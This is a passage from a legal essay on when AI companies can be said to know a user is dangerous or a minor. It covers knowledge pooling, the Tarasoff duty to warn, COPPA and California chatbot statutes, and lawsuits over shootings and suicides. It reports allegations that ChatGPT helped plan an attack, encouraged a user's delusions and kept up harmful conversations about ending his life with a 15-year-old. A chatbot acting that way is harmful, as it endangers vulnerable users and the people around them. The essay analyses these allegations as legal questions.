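The second account raises the possibility of pooling, in which a court adds together what different employees know. One employee might have known why OpenAI banned the first account, while another knew of details in the second that pointed to the same person. Neither would know that a user banned for violent conversations had returned, but together they would have enough information to work it out.

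American courts disagree about whether a company knows something when each of its employees knows only part of it. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a bank had failed to report a customer's large cash withdrawals. The trial judge told the jury that if three employees each knew a different part of the reporting rules, the bank knew them all, and the appeals court approved. In 2010 another federal appeals court refused to allow this in a fraud case against Science Applications International Corporation, because it would let a jury combine several innocent states of mind into a guilty one. Pooling employees' knowledge is easier to defend when the only issue is which facts a company had than when the claim requires somebody to have acted in bad faith.

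The rank of the person who knew can also matter. California allows punitive damages, which punish the defendant and are added to the victim's compensation, for conscious disregard of other people's safety. To recover them from a company, a plaintiff generally has to show that an officer, director or managing agent took part in the misconduct, approved it or knew of it. A classifier's score doesn't meet this requirement, nor does a junior reviewer's opinion unless it reached someone senior.

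### Tarasoff and the duty to warn

Even if OpenAI knew that a user was dangerous, it did not necessarily have a legal duty to tell anyone. Under the common law, people generally have no duty to protect strangers from a third person. The main exception is a special relationship, such as that between a jailer and a prisoner.

In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court applied this exception to therapists. Prosenjit Poddar, a patient at a university hospital, had told his psychologist that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. The clinicians decided that he needed confinement and notified the campus police, who questioned him, found him rational and released him after he promised to stay away from her. Nobody warned her, and he killed her. The court held that a therapist must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim if he determines,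 or under the standards of his profession should have determined, that a patient presents a serious danger of violence to another person.

The words "or should have determined" make this partly a standard of constructive knowledge. California's legislature later narrowed it with a 1985 statute, since amended, under which a psychotherapist is liable for failing to protect someone only if the patient communicated a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim. According to Lior, 29 American states now impose a duty to warn or protect, 17 permit but do not require therapists to disclose threats, and four recognise no such duty.

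Lior favours a limited duty to warn for AI companies. She argues that a company, like a therapist, can have special knowledge of a danger, but that it owes its users less confidentiality, so a warning would be less of a breach. Most large chatbots already have systems that flag dangerous conversations. The duty would also let courts consider whether the company behaved reasonably without first deciding whether a chatbot is a product or how a neural network produced a particular sentence.

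She also sets out serious objections. Even trained therapists predict violence badly, and a company's moderators have less training and have never met the user. A chatbot has millions of users, far more than a therapist has patients, and many of them write about violence without intending any, so most warnings could be false alarms. Companies might increase their surveillance to protect themselves, and governments might obtain the data. Often there is no identifiable victim to warn.

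In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a county released a young offender who had said he would kill a child in his neighbourhood, and he then killed one. The California Supreme Court held that the county had no duty to warn the neighbourhood, because he had not identified a particular child. If no message in the Tumbler Ridge records mentions the school, OpenAI can make a similar argument. The plaintiffs can answer that OpenAI should have told the police, who could have investigated without knowing the target.

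The duty is harder to extend to suicide, at least in California. In *Bellah v. Greenson* (1978), an appeals court refused to require a psychiatrist to warn a patient's parents that she might kill herself. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the state's supreme court declined to impose a duty to prevent suicide on church counsellors who were not therapists. ChatGPT is like those counsellors in some respects, since people confide in it and it has no licence. But the church had not designed its counsellors, and nobody alleged that they had urged the young man in *Nally* to die. The families in *Raine* and *Shamblin* accuse OpenAI of contributing to the danger, which differs from failing to rescue someone from it.

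In the Tumbler Ridge litigation, Mark Stacey, whose wife was one of the victims, invoked the *Tarasoff* duty to protect on October 29. OpenAI and Altman replied in a November 18 brief that neither they nor ChatGPT are licensed psychotherapists under California law. *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits* (Field, 2026) describes this as a request not to hold OpenAI to a psychotherapist's standard on credible threats.

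This argument is strong on the statute, which applies to psychotherapists, but weaker on the principle behind *Tarasoff*, because the court relied on the relationship between therapist and patient and not simply on a licence. The plaintiffs face a further obstacle because the profession's standards determined what a therapist should have realised, and chatbot moderators have no comparable profession. A court could use OpenAI's threshold for calling the police, but the company wrote that threshold itself.

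The case for a duty seems strongest after a classifier has flagged an account and trained staff have reviewed it and judged the threat credible. By then, staff have already read the private messages and ruled out many of the false alarms. All of Lior's objections would apply to a duty that began with every flag.

OpenAI also argued in September that the cases belong in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). The choice of court could affect the duty to warn. In *Smith v. Jones* (1999), the Supreme Court of Canada allowed a psychiatrist to disclose what an accused man had told him about planned attacks, because there was a clear, serious and imminent danger to an identifiable group. The court didn't impose a general duty to disclose.

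### Florida State University: could OpenAI have known?

Phoenix Ikner is accused of killing two people and wounding six others at Florida State University in April 2025, and has pleaded not guilty. In May 2026 the family of Tiru Chabba, who was killed in the shooting, sued OpenAI in a federal court in Florida. The family alleges that Ikner sent ChatGPT thousands of messages before the shooting, and that ChatGPT helped him plan the attack and encouraged his delusions. OpenAI responded that ChatGPT gave factual answers available in public sources and did not promote illegal or harmful activity.

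In their complaint, as quoted by News From The States, the family alleges that the conversations taken together would have led "any thinking human" to conclude that Ikner was contemplating an imminent plan to harm others. They say ChatGPT either "defectively failed to connect the dots" or was never properly designed to recognise the threat. In this passage, they claim that ChatGPT should have recognised the plan, as a human reader would have, not that it knew of the plan.

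In September, Curley (2026) reported in the legal news service Law360 that OpenAI had argued against one woman's suit that it "could not have known" Ikner's plans and had no duty to warn anyone. In October, the company asked the court to dismiss three suits. Field (2026), in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, summarises its position that chatbots aren't liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT isn't a product. After the plaintiffs amended their complaints, OpenAI moved to dismiss again in November, arguing that established law doesn't recognise such claims (Mathur-Ashton, 2026).

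Chabba's widow has replied that OpenAI cannot use the First Amendment's protection of free speech to shield its conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. The family's position on foreseeability is in the original complaint, where they allege that ChatGPT's design created an obvious and foreseeable risk to the public.

"Could not have known" is a good answer to an allegation of actual knowledge, because no employee seems to have read the messages and a plan in somebody's head is hard to know about anyway. It only partly answers the other claims. If the messages gave enough signs, a careful company might have had reason to suspect a plan, and a design can be negligent because it creates a general risk of helping violent people. Against those claims, OpenAI relies more on its argument that it had no duty to warn.

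The family's argument is about thousands of messages taken together, so showing that each of ChatGPT's answers was factual doesn't rebut it. A factual answer can be harmless to one person and dangerous to another, depending on what that person has said before.

But the family's "thinking human" already knows about the attack, and people who know of a disaster tend to find the warning signs obvious. A fair test would mix Ikner's conversations with those of many users who wrote about similar subjects and harmed nobody, then ask readers who didn't know the outcomes which users they considered dangerous. The result would support the family if readers reliably chose Ikner and few of the others, but it would support OpenAI if they also chose dozens of harmless users. Attacks are so rare that most such warnings would then be wrong.

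### Statutes that use the word "knows"

Legislators writing rules about children have to decide what counts as knowing. The federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) requires online services to get parental consent before collecting personal information from a child under 13. It applies to services directed at children and to any other operator with actual knowledge that it is collecting information from a child.

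COPPA's standard of actual knowledge doesn't require the operator of a general service such as ChatGPT to investigate every user's age. The operator does gain actual knowledge if it asks for a date of birth and the user gives one that makes her nine, or if a parent writes in to complain. It is much less clear whether the operator has actual knowledge if a girl mentions in a chat that she is in fourth grade and no employee reads it. The model may use that information to adjust its vocabulary, but COPPA is about what the company operating the service knows.

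California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, regulates "companion chatbots", a term that covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. Some of its duties apply only when the operator "knows" that a user is a minor. The operator must then tell the user that they are talking to an AI, remind them to take a break at least every three hours, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images.

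The rules on suicide in the same law don't depend on knowledge. An operator must have a protocol for preventing its chatbot from producing content about suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm, and the protocol must refer users who express suicidal ideation to a crisis service. The expression itself triggers the referral, so the operator can comply without distinguishing a desperate user from a novelist. This makes the rule a sensible way to treat cases B and C, at least if the words amount to an expression of suicidal thoughts.

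The parents of Mathias Habib, a Lebanese boy who died by suicide in April 2026, allege that ChatGPT was aware he was 15 and continued with harmful conversations about life and death, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). They also allege that he questioned it directly about ending his life 23 days before he died, and that it alerted neither them nor the authorities. If Mathias had stated his age, that information was available to the model whenever his message or a note of it was in the context. To apply a rule about what the *operator* knows to his case, a lawyer would still have to connect the chatbot's information to the company.

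Another California law avoids that problem by defining what counts as knowledge. AB 1043, enacted in 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, requires operating system companies to send apps a signal of the user's age range. An app developer that receives the signal is "deemed to have actual knowledge" of the age range, although it must use its own information instead if that information is clear and convincing. If an adult borrows a child's tablet, the law can therefore treat the developer as knowing that the user is a child. Philosophers would not call this knowledge, because it is false, but the rule has the practical advantage of giving developers a definite age range to act on.

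### What judges have decided so far

Several rulings in the OpenAI cases have been purely procedural. On February 3, 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy of the San Francisco Superior Court agreed to coordinate 12 state cases, including Raine, Shamblin and Brooks, as Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding 5431. OpenAI supported the request, while Adam Raine's father opposed it. The judge found the cases complex and suitable for joint handling, but did not decide whether ChatGPT or OpenAI knew about any user's state.

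The same is true of a federal case about Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself in August 2025. His estate sued OpenAI over his suicide, and a separate state case concerns his mother's death. OpenAI wanted the federal judge to pause or dismiss the estate's suit because the two cases overlap. According to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026), Judge Richard Seeborg refused on April 13 because there was "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve everything. The five-page ruling is about the relation between the two courts, although the headline of Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* might suggest a decision on liability.

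On the same day, state judge Harold Kahn in San Francisco ordered OpenAI to keep a man's ChatGPT account suspended until a further hearing on May 6, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). A woman had sued OpenAI, alleging that the man, her former boyfriend, used ChatGPT to harass her and would use it to plan threats. Such an order protects someone temporarily and doesn't establish that her allegations are true. But the suit did inform OpenAI of them, and a company that has received a specific warning about a named user can no longer say that it had no notice of the allegation.

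A court has ruled on the substance of such claims in a case against another company, Character.AI. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (May 2025), a mother sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, and Judge Anne Conway, of a federal court in Florida, let most of her claims go ahead. Conway treated the app as a product to the extent that the claims concerned defects in its design, and declined at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech. The decision established no facts, because a judge at this point assumes that the allegations are true and considers whether they would be legally sufficient. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026. A ruling by one trial judge doesn't bind the judges in the OpenAI cases.

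In the Tumbler Ridge litigation, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley is scheduled to hold a hearing on December 17 on moving the cases to British Columbia and on a request by Dow Jones, publisher of The Wall Street Journal, to open the records. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco*, published on December 1, describes the families, including the Habibs, as still learning whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

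### Liability without knowledge, and knowledge without liability

Whether ChatGPT is a product determines how much the families have to prove about knowledge. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a California manufacturer is liable for a defective design if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if the risks of the design outweigh its benefits. The manufacturer need not have known of the defect. It is liable for failure to warn only if the risk was known, or knowable from the science of the time. OpenAI argues in the Tumbler Ridge litigation that ChatGPT is a dynamic online service and not a static, tangible product. If it wins that argument, the plaintiffs will have to rely mainly on negligence, which requires foreseeability.

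| Legal basis | What the plaintiff has to show about knowledge | Could the company be liable if nobody knew of the user's state? |
|---|---|---|
| Defective design | Nothing | Yes |
| Failure to warn of a product's risks | Experts knew or could have known of the risk in general | Yes |
| Negligence | A reasonable company would have foreseen this kind of harm | Yes |
| A *Tarasoff* duty, in its original form | The therapist determined that the patient was dangerous, or should have | Yes, if a competent therapist would have realised |
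| COPPA, for a general service | The operator actually knew that the user was under 13 | No |
| Punitive damages against a company | Somebody senior consciously disregarded a danger | Yes, if the danger was to users in general |

The answer in the last row is yes because executives could have disregarded a danger to Adam Raine without having heard of him, if they knew that a feature endangered vulnerable people and released it anyway. His family's allegations about the design of ChatGPT may therefore matter more than the 377 flags.

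A legal claim can also fail even if the defendant had knowledge in the philosophical sense. Suppose the two employees in the Tumbler Ridge case knew, by any philosopher's standard, that Van Rootselaar was dangerous, because their belief was true, they had good evidence for it, and they would not have held it if her messages had been harmless. A court could accept all of this, attribute their knowledge to OpenAI, and still dismiss the claim on the ground that the company had no duty to tell the police.
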